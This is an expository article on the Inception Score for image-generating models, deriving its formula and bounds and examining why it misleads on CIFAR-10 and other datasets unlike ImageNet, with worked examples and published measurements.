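# Weaknesses of the Inception Score on Datasets Other Than ImageNet

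## How the Inception Score works and what it assumes

Researchers use the Inception Score (IS) to rate image-generating models. To compute it, they run a large set of generated images through an existing image classifier. The score rises when the classifier gives each image one confident label and when the set as a whole receives many different labels. A higher score should mean better images. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) proposed the score as an automatic substitute for human judges. It is still in use. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026), a paper on image generators, lists it as a measure of "image confidence and class variety".

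A generative image model learns from example images to produce new ones of the same kind. Salimans and colleagues worked on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pair two neural networks. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image. The discriminator learns to tell the generator's images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

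### Why image generators are hard to score

Image generators are harder to evaluate than classifiers because a newly generated image has no correct answer to compare it with. Every image in a classifier's test set has one, so we can count the classifier's mistakes.

The usual statistical way to evaluate a generative model is log-likelihood, which is high when the model assigns high probability to real images it did not train on. A GAN can generate any number of images but provides no way to compute that probability. Even when log-likelihood is available, it is a poor guide to how the images look. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows this with a mixture that draws from an excellent model 1% of the time and outputs white noise the other 99%. The mixture's log-likelihood is lower than the excellent model's by at most ln 100, or about 4.61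 nats (a unit of information, defined below). On 32×32 images, two models can differ by thousands of nats, so the mixture scores almost as well as the excellent model. Conversely, a lookup table of stored training images produces convincing images but has a very poor likelihood on new ones.

One workaround, the Parzen window estimate, draws samples from the model, puts a small bell curve around each, and uses the sum of the curves to estimate the probability of test images. Theis and colleagues collected such estimates for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Higher is better, but samples from the true distribution scored 243 nats, while a simple model built with k-means clustering scored 313. A measure that ranks a crude model above real data is not much use, and any score computed from samples alone needs to be checked for the same problem.

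Salimans and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to sort real images from generated ones. The results depended on how the task was set up and how motivated the workers were. Unlike an automatic score, the workers also got better at spotting flaws once they received feedback on their mistakes, which changed the results drastically.

### Labels, entropy and KL divergence

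The Inception Score uses the Inception v3 classifier, here called the Inception network, which sorts images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a dataset of 1.2 million images (Barratt and Sharma, 2018, *A Note on the Inception Score*). Many of the classes are very specific, such as individual dog breeds, fox squirrel, container ship and milk can. For an image $x$, the network outputs 1,000 probabilities that add up to one, called the label distribution, $p(y|x)$, where $y$ is the label. The average of the label distributions over all generated images is the overall label distribution, $p(y)$.

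Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$$

Entropy is in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. It is zero when one label has all the probability and $\log k$ when $k$ labels are equally likely. Two equally likely labels therefore have an entropy of 1 bit, and a thousand have 9.97 bits (6.91 nats).

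The score uses two entropies that differ only in whether averaging comes before or after taking the entropy. The conditional entropy, $H(y|x)$, is the average entropy of the images' individual label distributions. The marginal entropy, $H(y)$, is the entropy of the average label distribution. If half the images are container ships and half are milk cans, and the network is certain about every one, the conditional entropy is zero and the marginal entropy is 1 bit.

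The last ingredient is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution $p$ departs from a distribution $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

### The formula and its limits

For each generated image, take the KL divergence between its own label distribution and the overall one. Average over the images and exponentiate:

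$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x) \,\|\, p(y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over generated images. Salimans and colleagues added the exponential to make the values easier to compare, and it does not change how models rank.

Taking that logarithm and splitting the fraction inside the KL divergence gives two terms:

$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p(y|x) \ln p(y|x) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p(y|x) \ln p(y)$$

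The first term is minus the conditional entropy. In the second, $\ln p(y)$ is the same for every image, so the average acts only on $p(y|x)$ and turns it into $p(y)$. What remains is $\sum_y p(y) \ln p(y)$, which is minus the marginal entropy, and the sign in front flips it. Hence

$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = H(y) - H(y|x)$$

Barratt and Sharma point out that this difference is the mutual information between image and label, which measures how much knowing the image reduces uncertainty about the label. A model can raise it by producing images that the classifier labels more confidently or by producing a wider spread of labels, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

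The scale runs from 1 to 1,000. Both ends follow from the fact that a KL divergence is never negative, which takes one line to prove. Since $\ln t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \le \sum_y \big(q(y) - p(y)\big) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The logarithm of IS is an average of KL divergences, which are never negative, so IS is at least $e^0 = 1$. The KL divergence of any class distribution $p$ from the uniform distribution over the 1,000 classes is $\ln 1000 - H(p)$. Since this cannot be negative either, the entropy $H(p)$ is at most $\ln 1000$. $\ln \mathrm{IS}$ equals the entropy of the marginal class distribution minus the conditional entropy, which is at least zero, so $\ln \mathrm{IS} \le \ln 1000$ and IS is at most 1,000.

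A set of images reaches the maximum score only if the network gives every image a single label with probability one and uses all 1,000 labels equally often. It gets the minimum score of 1 whenever every image has the same label distribution, whatever that distribution is. A model whose images resemble no class, and so get equal probability for every class, would therefore score exactly 1, because each label distribution would equal the overall one and every divergence would be zero. One of the NIPS conference's referees for *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) had suspected that such a model could score well.

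The proof holds for any number $K$ of labels, not just 1,000, and *Poolformer* (Gallo Fernández, 2025) gives it in this general form. The paper also uses the score on generated audio, with a classifier that recognises ten spoken digits, so the best possible score is 10. A score of 9 would be close to perfect there but very low for a model of all ImageNet, so a score cannot be interpreted without knowing the classifier's labels.

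### A worked example with two labels

Suppose the classifier has only two labels, cat and dog. It assigns the distribution (0.9, 0.1) to half the generated images and (0.1, 0.9) to the other half. The average is (0.5, 0.5), so the marginal entropy is 1 bit. Each image has an entropy of $0.9 \log_2(1/0.9) + 0.1 \log_2(1/0.1)$, which is 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits. The difference is 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats, so the Inception Score is $e^{0.368}$, or about 1.445. The maximum with two labels is 2.

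| One half of the images | The other half | Marginal entropy (bits) | Conditional entropy (bits) | IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2.000 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.469 | 1.445 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 1 | 0.971 | 1.020 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.469 | 0.469 | 1.000 |

When the network's outputs are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the most likely labels are still split evenly between cat and dog, but the score falls to about 1.02, close to the minimum of 1. In the bottom row, the model generates only cats, and the score is 1 even though the network classifies each image as confidently as in the 1.445 case.

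The exponential turns an entropy of $H$ nats into an effective number of labels, $e^H$, which is how many equally likely labels would have that entropy. The score is the effective number for the whole set divided by the effective number for a typical image. In the 1.445 case, that is 2 divided by 1.38.

### The standard procedure

Salimans and colleagues advised using a large number of images, such as 50,000, because the score is partly a measure of variety. In practice the calculation goes like this:

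1. Generate 50,000 images.
2. Resize each one to 299×299 pixels, the input size of the Inception network. *inception score pytorch*, a widely copied piece of scoring code, does this by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the missing pixels by blending their neighbours.
3. Run the network and keep the 50,000 label distributions.
4. Divide them into ten splits of 5,000. Within each split, compute the overall label distribution, the KL divergence of every image from it, the average divergence, and the exponential.
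5. Report the mean and the standard deviation of the ten scores.

Small images have to be enlarged a lot to fit the network. A 32×32 image has 1,024 pixels and the network takes in 89,401, so each original pixel covers about 87 pixels of the input. The input size has not changed since, and *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) still gives 299 pixels a side for Inception v3.

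Ten splits became a default in software, including *inception_score.py*, a modified copy of the usual scoring script. *Model evaluation tools for TF-GAN*, part of a library for training GANs, uses the same network weights as the original code from OpenAI, where Salimans and several co-authors worked, according to its notes. The standard deviation after the ± sign in results tables measures the spread among ten groups of images from one trained model. It doesn't show how much the score would change if someone trained the model again, which makes it easy to misread. The number of splits and the choice of software also affect the result.

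### The 2016 test against human judges

Salimans and colleagues first tried the Inception Score on CIFAR-10, although the score depends on an ImageNet classifier. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes the dataset as 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Salimans and colleagues also trained a GAN on ImageNet at 128×128 pixels. It produced animals with fur, eyes and noses in anatomically impossible arrangements, and they showed those pictures without giving an Inception Score for them.

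On CIFAR-10, the researchers gave Mechanical Turk workers an even mix of real images and images from their best model. The workers sorted 78.7% correctly, where guessing would get 50%. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of generated images by Inception Score, presumably ranking each image by its own KL term, the workers' accuracy dropped to 71.4%, so the higher-scoring images were harder to recognise as fakes. The researchers took the test themselves and got more than 95% right. They suspected that the workers were either unfamiliar with CIFAR-10 or not trying very hard.

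The researchers also scored whole models. Real CIFAR-10 images scored highest, at 11.24, so the score at least avoids the problem with Parzen estimates, which can rank generated images above real ones. The best GAN scored 8.09. When the researchers removed the component that lets the discriminator compare images with one another to detect a generator that repeats itself, the score fell to 3.87. Every model that had even partly collapsed, producing near-copies of the same image, scored low.

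The drop from 78.7% to 71.4% is evidence about single images. The workers judged pictures one at a time, so the test could not detect a lack of variety, and a filtered set full of near-copies of one convincing ship might have done just as well. The test also compared images from a single model, whereas people use the score to rank different models. The 2016 evidence for ranking consists of the low scores of collapsed models and the researchers' opinion, which they labelled as such, that the score agreed with how the samples looked to them.

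Another NIPS referee asked for the sample sizes of the human tests. The paper reports 2,000 votes for a similar test on MNIST but gives no figure for CIFAR-10. The number matters because chance would almost never produce a difference of 7.3 percentage points with 2,000 votes in each condition, but with 100 votes in each, that difference would be little more than one standard error.

In a far larger experiment, reported in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) collected 207,000 responses from more than 1,000 paid participants, who judged images from 41 models as real or fake. Thirteen of the models were trained on CIFAR-10, and the rest on ImageNet, faces or bedrooms. No existing metric in the study, including the Inception Score, correlated strongly with the human judgements. This does not contradict the 2016 filtering result, which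 concerned the best images from one model. But researchers want the score for ranking models, and the later study is much better evidence of how well it does that.

Salimans and colleagues called the score a "rough guide to evaluate models that were trained via some independent criterion". They warned that optimising it directly would yield adversarial examples, which are images tuned to make a classifier assign a confident label even though they don't look like the thing the label names.

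### The four assumptions

The score was soon used well beyond CIFAR-10. Barratt and Sharma found it in papers on bedrooms, flowers and celebrity faces, among other subjects. A common source of faces is the *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* from MMLAB at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, which has 202,599 images of 10,177 celebrities, each image labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Bedrooms usually come from LSUN, which has about a million labelled images in each of ten scene categories (Yu, Seff and colleagues, *LSUN*, 2015), though *SecureT2I* (2025) puts the bedroom category at around 3 million.

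Anyone who reports an Inception Score on data like these takes four things for granted:

1. A confident label means a good image. Salimans and colleagues reasoned that an image with a meaningful object in it should get a low-entropy label distribution. The score runs the inference the other way, from low entropy to a meaningful object. It also needs the network to be confident about good images in the first place, and on real CIFAR-10 photographs it is much less confident than on ImageNet's.

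2. Evenly spread labels mean varied images. The formula counts labels, so differences between two images with the same label distribution add nothing. The spread is not always the model's own doing, either. Some models take the desired class as an input, and for those *From Pixels, Without Pre-training* (2026) draws exactly 50 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

3. No real images are needed. Both $p(y|x)$ and $p(y)$ come from generated images alone. In the set of metrics that *From Pixels, Without Pre-training* reports, every one except the Inception Score also reads a batch of real images, including the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the two sets. If a model trained on bedrooms began to produce container ships and milk cans, nothing in the IS formula would count that as a mistake.

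4. The scores of different models can be compared. The NIPS referee who worried about flat label distributions was on firmer ground here. The referee accepted the score for models of a similar kind but doubted that it would hold between, say, GANs and variational autoencoders, another family of generators, because nobody understood the metric's behaviour well. A comparison also requires that both teams used the same network weights, the same resizing and the same number of splits, and papers do not always make that easy to check.

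## Does a confident label mean a good image?

Real photographs are the easiest way to test whether good images get confident labels. They already have whatever makes a generated image good, so if the assumption holds, the Inception network should be confident about nearly all of them.

There is a reasonable argument that a confident label means a good image. Salimans and colleagues built the score to measure the "objectness" of an image, and they suspected that people judge images in much the same way, by the cues that help them recognize what kind of object is shown. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2017), in *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D_r(x)) Alternative*, assume that a good sample should get one confident label when the classes are exclusive, meaning that each image belongs to exactly one.

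Researchers still assume, without that condition, that a confident label means a good image. The survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) repeats the assumption, though it warns that the score can mislead on data other than ImageNet. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) reports an Inception Score for generated animal faces and takes higher scores to mean "both confident classifications and diverse outputs".

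### The network's confidence about real images

Barratt and Sharma measured the average conditional entropy of two sets of real images and one set of random noise, with pixel values drawn uniformly from 0 to 255. The last column below gives each entropy as an effective number of labels.

| Images | Average conditional entropy (bits) | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation photographs | 1.97 | 4 |
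| CIFAR-10 training photographs | 4.664 | 25 |
| Random noise | 6.512 | 91 |
| Highest possible value | 9.97 | 1,000 |

The CIFAR-10 photographs are closer to noise than to ImageNet in entropy, which enters the logarithm of the score. Their entropy is 1.85 bits below that of the noise and 2.69 bits above that of the ImageNet photographs. Their label count is closer to ImageNet's, at 25 compared with 4 for ImageNet and 91 for noise. But 25 labels is far from one confident label, and all of these images are genuine photographs.

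Even ImageNet's own photographs average about four labels, though the dataset gives each image only one correct label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that photographs often contain several things. Desk, monitor, mouse and computer keyboard are all ImageNet classes, and an ordinary office picture could contain all four. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet images have more than one plausible label. So the condition about exclusive classes already fails for a good part of the network's training data.

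CIFAR-10 photographs mostly show a single object, so something else must explain their much higher entropy. There are three likely causes.

### One animal, many labels

ImageNet's 1,000 classes do not include "cat". Russakovsky and colleagues did not allow any class to be a broader category of another, so including "Siamese cat" ruled out "cat". In 2012 they also replaced 90 of the classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, which brought the number of breeds to 120.

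A classifier can therefore assign nearly all its probability to cats and still have a high-entropy output. ImageNet has five domestic cat classes: tabby, tiger cat, Persian, Siamese and Egyptian. If the network divides its probability evenly among them, the entropy is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, which is more than the average for an ImageNet photograph. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) lists the ImageNet classes that resemble a CIFAR-10 class, and the counts below for birds, frogs and trucks come from that list. The truck count includes only the obvious ones: fire engine, garbage truck, moving van, pickup, tow truck and trailer truck.

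| CIFAR-10 class | Matching ImageNet labels | Entropy of an even spread (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | 3 | 1.58 |
| Cat | 5 | 2.32 |
| Truck | 6 | 2.58 |
| Bird | 59 | 5.88 |
| Dog | 120 | 6.91 |

For a photograph of a dog, if the network split all of its probability evenly among the dog breeds, the entropy of its prediction would be 6.91 bits, which is higher than the average for random noise.

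If the network also has some doubt about the animal, the two uncertainties add up. Entropy obeys a chain rule:

$$H(\text{label}) = H(\text{animal}) + \sum_a p(a)\, H(\text{label} \mid a)$$

Suppose a classifier gives an image an 80% probability of being a cat and 20% of being a dog, spread evenly over the breeds of each. Uncertainty about the animal contributes 0.72 bits of entropy, and uncertainty about the breed contributes $0.8 \times 2.32 + 0.2 \times 6.91 = 3.24$ bits, for a total of 3.96. A classifier with only the labels cat and dog, equally unsure about the animal, would give the same image an entropy of 0.72 bits.

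The animal faces in *Beyond the Loss Curve* show how breed labels can affect a whole score. The dataset, AFHQ, has three classes (cat, dog and wild). The generated faces scored 6.24 ± 3.57, but a classifier with only those three labels could not have given a score above 3, so the Inception network must have divided the faces more finely. The score also depends only on the difference between the marginal and conditional entropies, here 1.83 nats, so it doesn't show how confident the classifications were.

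### Subjects with no label

The standard 1,000 ImageNet classes include neither deer nor any particular species of deer. When *RNNPool* (2020), a paper on small image classifiers, assembled an ImageNet counterpart to CIFAR-10, it had to take the deer images from the full ImageNet database, which has more than 21,000 categories. Some of its other matches were loose, such as a bulbul for bird, a golden retriever for dog and a horse cart for horse.

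The network must divide its probability among 1,000 labels, which include neither "deer" nor "something else". Given a good photograph of a deer, it may spread the probability thinly over many animals, which raises the entropy. Or it may put most of the probability on one wrong label, and then the photograph scores well. Barratt and Sharma found that hartebeest, an African antelope, is among the ten labels the network uses most on CIFAR-10, and deer are the likely source. The score never compares a label with the truth, so a confident wrong label counts as much as a confident correct one.

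This problem is worse for datasets that have almost nothing in common with ImageNet. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) reports low scores on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and attributes them to the fact that numbers typically don't appear among ImageNet's classes. Generating better house numbers would not fix this mismatch.

### Small images

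Enlarging CIFAR-10's 32-pixel photographs to fit the Inception network adds no detail. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*. To test whether their GAN's 128×128 images held any more information than enlarged 32×32 ones, they shrank images to various sizes, enlarged them again by bilinear interpolation, and recorded how often the network labeled them correctly.

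The network correctly classified 24% of real ImageNet photographs at 32 pixels, 54% of the same photographs at 64, and 81% at both 128 and 256. Accuracy on the GAN's images was much lower but also fell with resolution, from 10.1% at 128 pixels to 5.0% after shrinking to 32. The researchers also enlarged images beyond their original size to confirm that extra pixels alone don't make an image easier to classify.

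This experiment measured accuracy, not the Inception Score. Odena and colleagues chose accuracy because it is easier to interpret, can be computed class by class, and shows whether an image belongs to the class that the model was supposed to generate. Borji's *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) reprints the graph, but its caption presents it as the sensitivity of the Inception Score to resolution, and the paper lists resolution among the score's weaknesses.

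Borji's conclusion is probably right, but it assumes that a network that gets fewer answers right is also less sure of them, which would raise the entropy. Neural networks can be confidently wrong, and then the entropy would stay low even as accuracy fell sharply. The entropy of 4.664 bits on CIFAR-10 suggests that the network does mostly become unsure on 32-pixel images.

Low resolution and fine-grained labels also make each other worse. An image 32 pixels wide is often enough to recognise a dog, but rarely enough to tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, which are separate ImageNet classes. These measurements don't show how much each cause contributes to the gap between 1.97 and 4.664 bits. Shrinking ImageNet's validation photographs to 32 pixels and measuring the entropy of the predicted labels, instead of their accuracy, would isolate the part due to resolution.

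### Trucks and birds

The penalty may matter more because it varies between CIFAR-10 images. In *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2017) computed the entropy of the ImageNet classifier's predictions for each CIFAR-10 training photograph and averaged it by class. The average was 2.14 for trucks and 3.80 for birds.

The paper prints these figures without a unit, but they are almost certainly in nats, because the formula beside them uses the same entropies in a natural exponential. The paper's sample photographs are also grouped into bands of entropy, the highest of which runs from 6 to 7, and 1,000 labels allow at most 6.91 nats. Barratt and Sharma's average of 4.664 bits is 3.23 nats, which falls between the trucks and the birds, as an average over all ten classes plausibly would. If the figures were in bits, the other eight classes would have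 to average 5.09 bits, far above even the birds.

The average entropy is 3.09 bits for trucks and 5.48 bits for birds, equivalent to about 8 and 45 equally likely labels. The bird average is close to the 5.88 bits of an even spread over all 59 bird labels, which fits the idea that the network often recognizes a bird but not which kind. The average doesn't prove this, since some of the probability may be on labels that aren't birds. Each photograph in the top band has an entropy of at least 6 nats, or 8.66 bits, which is higher than the average for squares of random noise.

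Zhou and colleagues then repeated the measurement with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and limited to its ten labels. This time 99.6% of the real photographs had an entropy below 0.05 nats, which requires more than 99% of the probability to be on a single label. Both measurements used the same pictures, so the difference between trucks and birds came from the classifier and its labels.

The matched classifier's 99.6% is somewhat inflated because these were training images, and a network tends to be most confident about images it has already learned. Confidence can also come more from training than from the data. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* includes a toy problem with two crescent-shaped clusters of points, where the researchers trained a network to make confident predictions on unlabelled data. After 1,000 steps it was extremely confident everywhere,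 but its boundary wound between individual points and cut through the clusters. So very low entropy under a matched classifier doesn't prove that an image is good either, although the measurement does show that the bird images aren't bad.

### What a generator gains

Suppose a model copies CIFAR-10 perfectly, so that a tenth of its images are birds and a tenth are trucks. If it then makes trucks in place of birds, its average conditional entropy drops by 0.166 nats, a tenth of the gap between the two classes. If the marginal entropy stayed the same, the Inception Score would rise by a factor of $e^{0.166}$, about 18%, even though the model had lost one of its ten classes and improved no image.

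Ranking single images by confidence has the same flaw. Sorting real CIFAR-10 photographs this way will put many trucks near the top and many birds near the bottom. This complicates the 2016 filtering test by Salimans and colleagues, in which the top 1% of images were harder to recognise as fakes. The filter may have picked better images, but it may also have changed the mix of classes, and some classes are surely easier to fake than others.

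Even an ideal classifier can give a more confident label to an unrealistic sample than to a typical one. Barratt and Sharma give an example in which the data are single numbers instead of images. Half come from a bell curve centred on −1 and half from one centred on +1, and the classifier is the best possible one for telling the two apart. If each curve has a variance of 2, a value of 1, at the centre of its class, gets a probability of only 73% and an entropy of 0.84 bits. A value of 10, which the real data would practically never produce, gets more than 99.99% and almost no entropy. Confidence rises with distance from the other class, and typical members of a class can be fairly close to the other one. The generator with the highest score sends half its output to minus infinity and half to plus infinity.

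In *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects* (2024), the Inception Score correlated negatively with human ratings of generated satellite images. Replacing the ImageNet classifier with one adapted to the subject helped only slightly. The experiment covered one narrow kind of image, and because it tested the complete score, the result can't be attributed to conditional entropy alone. Still, it suggests that a confident label may be a poor substitute for human judgement outside ImageNet.

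### The case for the defence

Defenders of the score can point out that it depends on marginal entropy as well as conditional entropy, so high conditional entropy doesn't show that the score is flawed if marginal entropy is also high. The 59 bird labels that make the classifier uncertain about a single bird also widen the spread of labels over the whole set. A model that stopped making birds would lose that spread, so the 18% gain above, calculated with marginal entropy held fixed, could shrink or disappear.

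There is some evidence that conditional entropy carries useful information too. Borji notes that in Zhou and colleagues' experiments it fell as their GANs trained on CIFAR-10, as it should if the images were improving. And if the score is used only to rank models, a penalty that is the same for every model does no harm. But the penalty is much larger for birds than for trucks, so it is the same for two models only if they generate the classes in similar proportions. Otherwise the ranking depends on whether the extra labels add as much to the marginal entropy as to the conditional entropy.

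## Do evenly spread labels mean varied images?

The marginal entropy, $H(y)$, is meant to measure how varied the images are, but it can do so only if the network's 1,000 labels match the differences that matter in the data. For CIFAR-10, they match poorly.

### Uneven labels from a balanced dataset

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so it should score high on a good measure of balance. But when Zhou and colleagues averaged the ImageNet classifier's label distributions over the CIFAR-10 training photographs, the probability was spread unevenly over the 1,000 labels. Even a perfect copy of CIFAR-10 would have less than the maximum marginal entropy, and a model could get closer to the maximum by making images less like the data.

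They also tracked the marginal entropy while GANs trained on CIFAR-10. It usually fell, although under the standard interpretation it should rise as the generator learns to make more kinds of images. In a shorter note from the same year, Zhou and colleagues reported that the entropy kept oscillating.

A falling marginal entropy need not mean that variety is shrinking. Rearranging the formula for the score gives

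$$H(y) = \ln \mathrm{IS} + H(y|x)$$

so if the marginal entropy falls while the score rises, the conditional entropy must be falling faster than the logarithm of the score is rising. The likely cause is that the images become easier to recognise. The network narrows each image down from many labels to a few, and labels that no image gets any more also disappear from the overall distribution.

### The ten most common labels

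Barratt and Sharma listed the ten labels that the Inception network predicts most often for CIFAR-10. They found several "obscure and confusing" and concluded that the overall label distribution is far from correct. They misread at least one label, so the list is less strange than they thought.

| Label | What it names in ImageNet | Closest CIFAR-10 class |
|---|---|---|
| Moving van | A truck | Truck |
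| Sorrel | A reddish-brown horse | Horse |
| Container ship | A ship | Ship |
| Airliner | A passenger plane | Airplane |
| Threshing machine | A farm machine | None |
| Hartebeest | An antelope | Deer |
| Amphibian | A vehicle for land and water | Automobile or truck |
| Japanese spaniel | A dog breed | Dog |
| Fox squirrel | A squirrel | None |
| Milk can | A metal container | None |

In ImageNet, "sorrel" means a horse, not a garden herb as Barratt and Sharma explained it. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that gives each meaning of a word its own entry. DanNet (2023), a Danish counterpart with links to WordNet, defines the entry that ImageNet uses as "a horse of a brownish orange to light brown color". The full name of the "amphibian" class is "amphibian, amphibious vehicle", so it refers to a vehicle, not to frogs. Five of the ten labels therefore fit a CIFAR-10 class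 directly, and hartebeest and amphibian come close.

A sensible label can still end up on the wrong photograph. Torfi, Beyki and Fox (2020), in *On the Evaluation of Generative Adversarial Networks By Discriminative Models*, show nine CIFAR-10 photographs with the labels that the network gave them. Two automobiles were labelled "sorrel", a bird "container ship", a ship "fox squirrel" and a frog "amphibian", which in ImageNet is a vehicle. Every label in the figure is from the same top ten, so the nine photographs were probably picked as examples. They show that such mistakes happen, but not how often.

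The list has no cats, birds or frogs, even though these make up three tenths of the dataset. ImageNet has only one class for ordinary horses, so horse photographs concentrate on a single label, while bird photographs are spread over as many as 59. How often a label appears, and therefore the marginal entropy, depends partly on how finely ImageNet divides the subject.

### What happens when ImageNet splits a class

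Suppose that a generator makes ten classes equally often and the network always recognises the class. Suppose too that ImageNet has $m$ labels for each class, with no overlap. If the network divides its probability evenly among the $m$ labels, in the same way for every image of the class, then

$$H(y) = \ln 10 + \ln m, \qquad H(y|x) = \ln m$$

The $\ln m$ cancels, so the score is 10 for any $m$. If the network instead assigns each image a single label with certainty, and the images of each class use its $m$ labels equally often, the conditional entropy is zero. The marginal entropy is still $\ln 10m$, so the score is $10m$.

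The table shows this calculation for five labels per class. In the third row, each image has one most likely label out of the five, and each label is the most likely one for an equal share of the images.

| Label distribution of each image | Marginal entropy (bits) | Conditional entropy (bits) | IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label for the whole class | 3.32 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 20% on each of five labels | 5.64 | 2.32 | 10.0 |
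| 40% on a favourite, 15% on each of the others | 5.64 | 2.17 | 11.1 |
| One certain label, varying between images | 5.64 | 0 | 50.0 |

Real CIFAR-10 images scored 11.24 in the 2016 test, even though the dataset has only ten classes. As the third row shows, a score above ten is possible if the network gives slightly more probability to different labels for different images of the same class.

This holds without the simplifying assumptions. Write $c$ for the true class of an image. Since the image determines its class, the mutual information between image and label splits in two:

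$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = I(y;c) + I(y;x\,|\,c)$$

The first term measures how well the labels separate the classes, and with ten classes it cannot exceed $\ln 10$. The second term measures how much the network's labels vary among images of the same class. For a score of 11.24, it must be at least $\ln(11.24/10)$, or 0.117 nats. Some of this variation comes from real variety in the images, such as different breeds of dog or types of truck. Some may come from errors, because labeling a few automobiles "sorrel" also makes the labels within a class vary.

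When the network gives each image one certain label, the mix of classes that maximises the score is badly unbalanced. Let class $c$ make up a share $p_c$ of the images and have $m_c$ labels, which its images use evenly. Then

$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = \sum_c p_c \ln \frac{m_c}{p_c} \le \ln \sum_c m_c$$

and the two sides are equal only when every label is equally common, which means that $p_c$ is proportional to $m_c$. Take frogs, cats, trucks, birds and dogs, with their 3, 5, 6, 59 and 120 ImageNet labels. A generator that makes the five classes equally often would score about 72. One that makes 62% dogs, 31% birds and less than 2% frogs would score 193. No generator of 32-pixel images gets such certain breed labels, so the real effect is much weaker, but taken literally, "evenly spread labels" means mostly dogs.

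### A small difference between two large numbers

On real CIFAR-10 photographs, the conditional entropy averages about 4.7 bits. The logarithm of the score is between 3.3 and 3.5 bits, depending on the version of the network, so the marginal entropy is about 8 bits. These entropies correspond to about 25 effective labels for a typical image and about 250 for the whole set.

Small changes in either entropy therefore change the score a lot. If the marginal entropy rises by 0.1 bits, or little more than 1%, the score rises by 7%. Zhou and colleagues compiled published CIFAR-10 scores for seven GANs, including their own, which range from 7.72 to 8.91. That range corresponds to a change of 0.21 bits in the difference between the two entropies.

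This is harmless as long as both entropies are inflated by the same amount, as in the second row of the table above. For example, the conditional entropy of random noise is about 6.5 bits, so the marginal entropy of a set of noise images must be at least that high. But the network responds to all noise in much the same way, so the two entropies nearly cancel. Lightning AI's *Inception Score* page, part of the documentation for its scoring software, reports a score of about 1.05 for 100 images of random pixels. The score handles this case correctly, but the example also shows that marginal entropy alone does not measure variety.

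### Losing whole classes

The 18% gain from generating trucks instead of birds assumed a fixed marginal entropy, but the swap would change that entropy. Because of the cancellation, the score equals the effective number of classes if the network separates the classes perfectly and labels all images of a class alike. With eight classes at 10% and trucks at 20%, the score then falls from 10 to 8.71, or by 13%.

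In most experiments, losing a class lowers the Inception Score. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, built sets of real CIFAR-10 photographs from the first class only, then the first two, and so on up to all ten. The score generally rose with each added class. Zhou and colleagues ran a simulation in which each of $N$ points represented a different class and had a certain label. They dropped points at random, 1,000 times for each number dropped, and the score generally rose with the number of classes kept.

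When all the classes are equally common, the score equals the number of classes left, so the simulation could only have come out one way. Another simulation used a bell-shaped distribution over the classes, and there the word "generally" is necessary, because dropping a class can raise the score. For example, if one class makes up 80% of the data and two others 10% each, the score is 1.89. If the generator drops the largest class, the other two become equally common and the score rises to 2, even though the generator now misses 80% of the data.

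Classes that the network cannot recognise are another exception. Suppose the network has no useful label for a class that makes up a tenth of the images, and gives each of those images the same label distribution as the dataset overall. Each of these images then has a KL divergence of zero. Dropping them leaves the overall distribution unchanged and raises the average divergence by a factor of 1/0.9, which would take a score of 11.24 to about 14.7. Real classes are not this extreme, and the rising scores in the experiment by Sajjadi and colleagues suggest that no CIFAR-10 class comes close. A dataset less like ImageNet could have classes that do.

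### One image for each class

The score is much worse at detecting missing variety inside a class. A generator with within-class collapse makes nearly the same image repeatedly for a given class. If it makes only one image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the network labels each one correctly and with certainty, it gets the maximum score of 1,000. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), a large comparison of GANs, makes this point. The 50,000 real photographs in ImageNet's validation set score only about 63 to 66.

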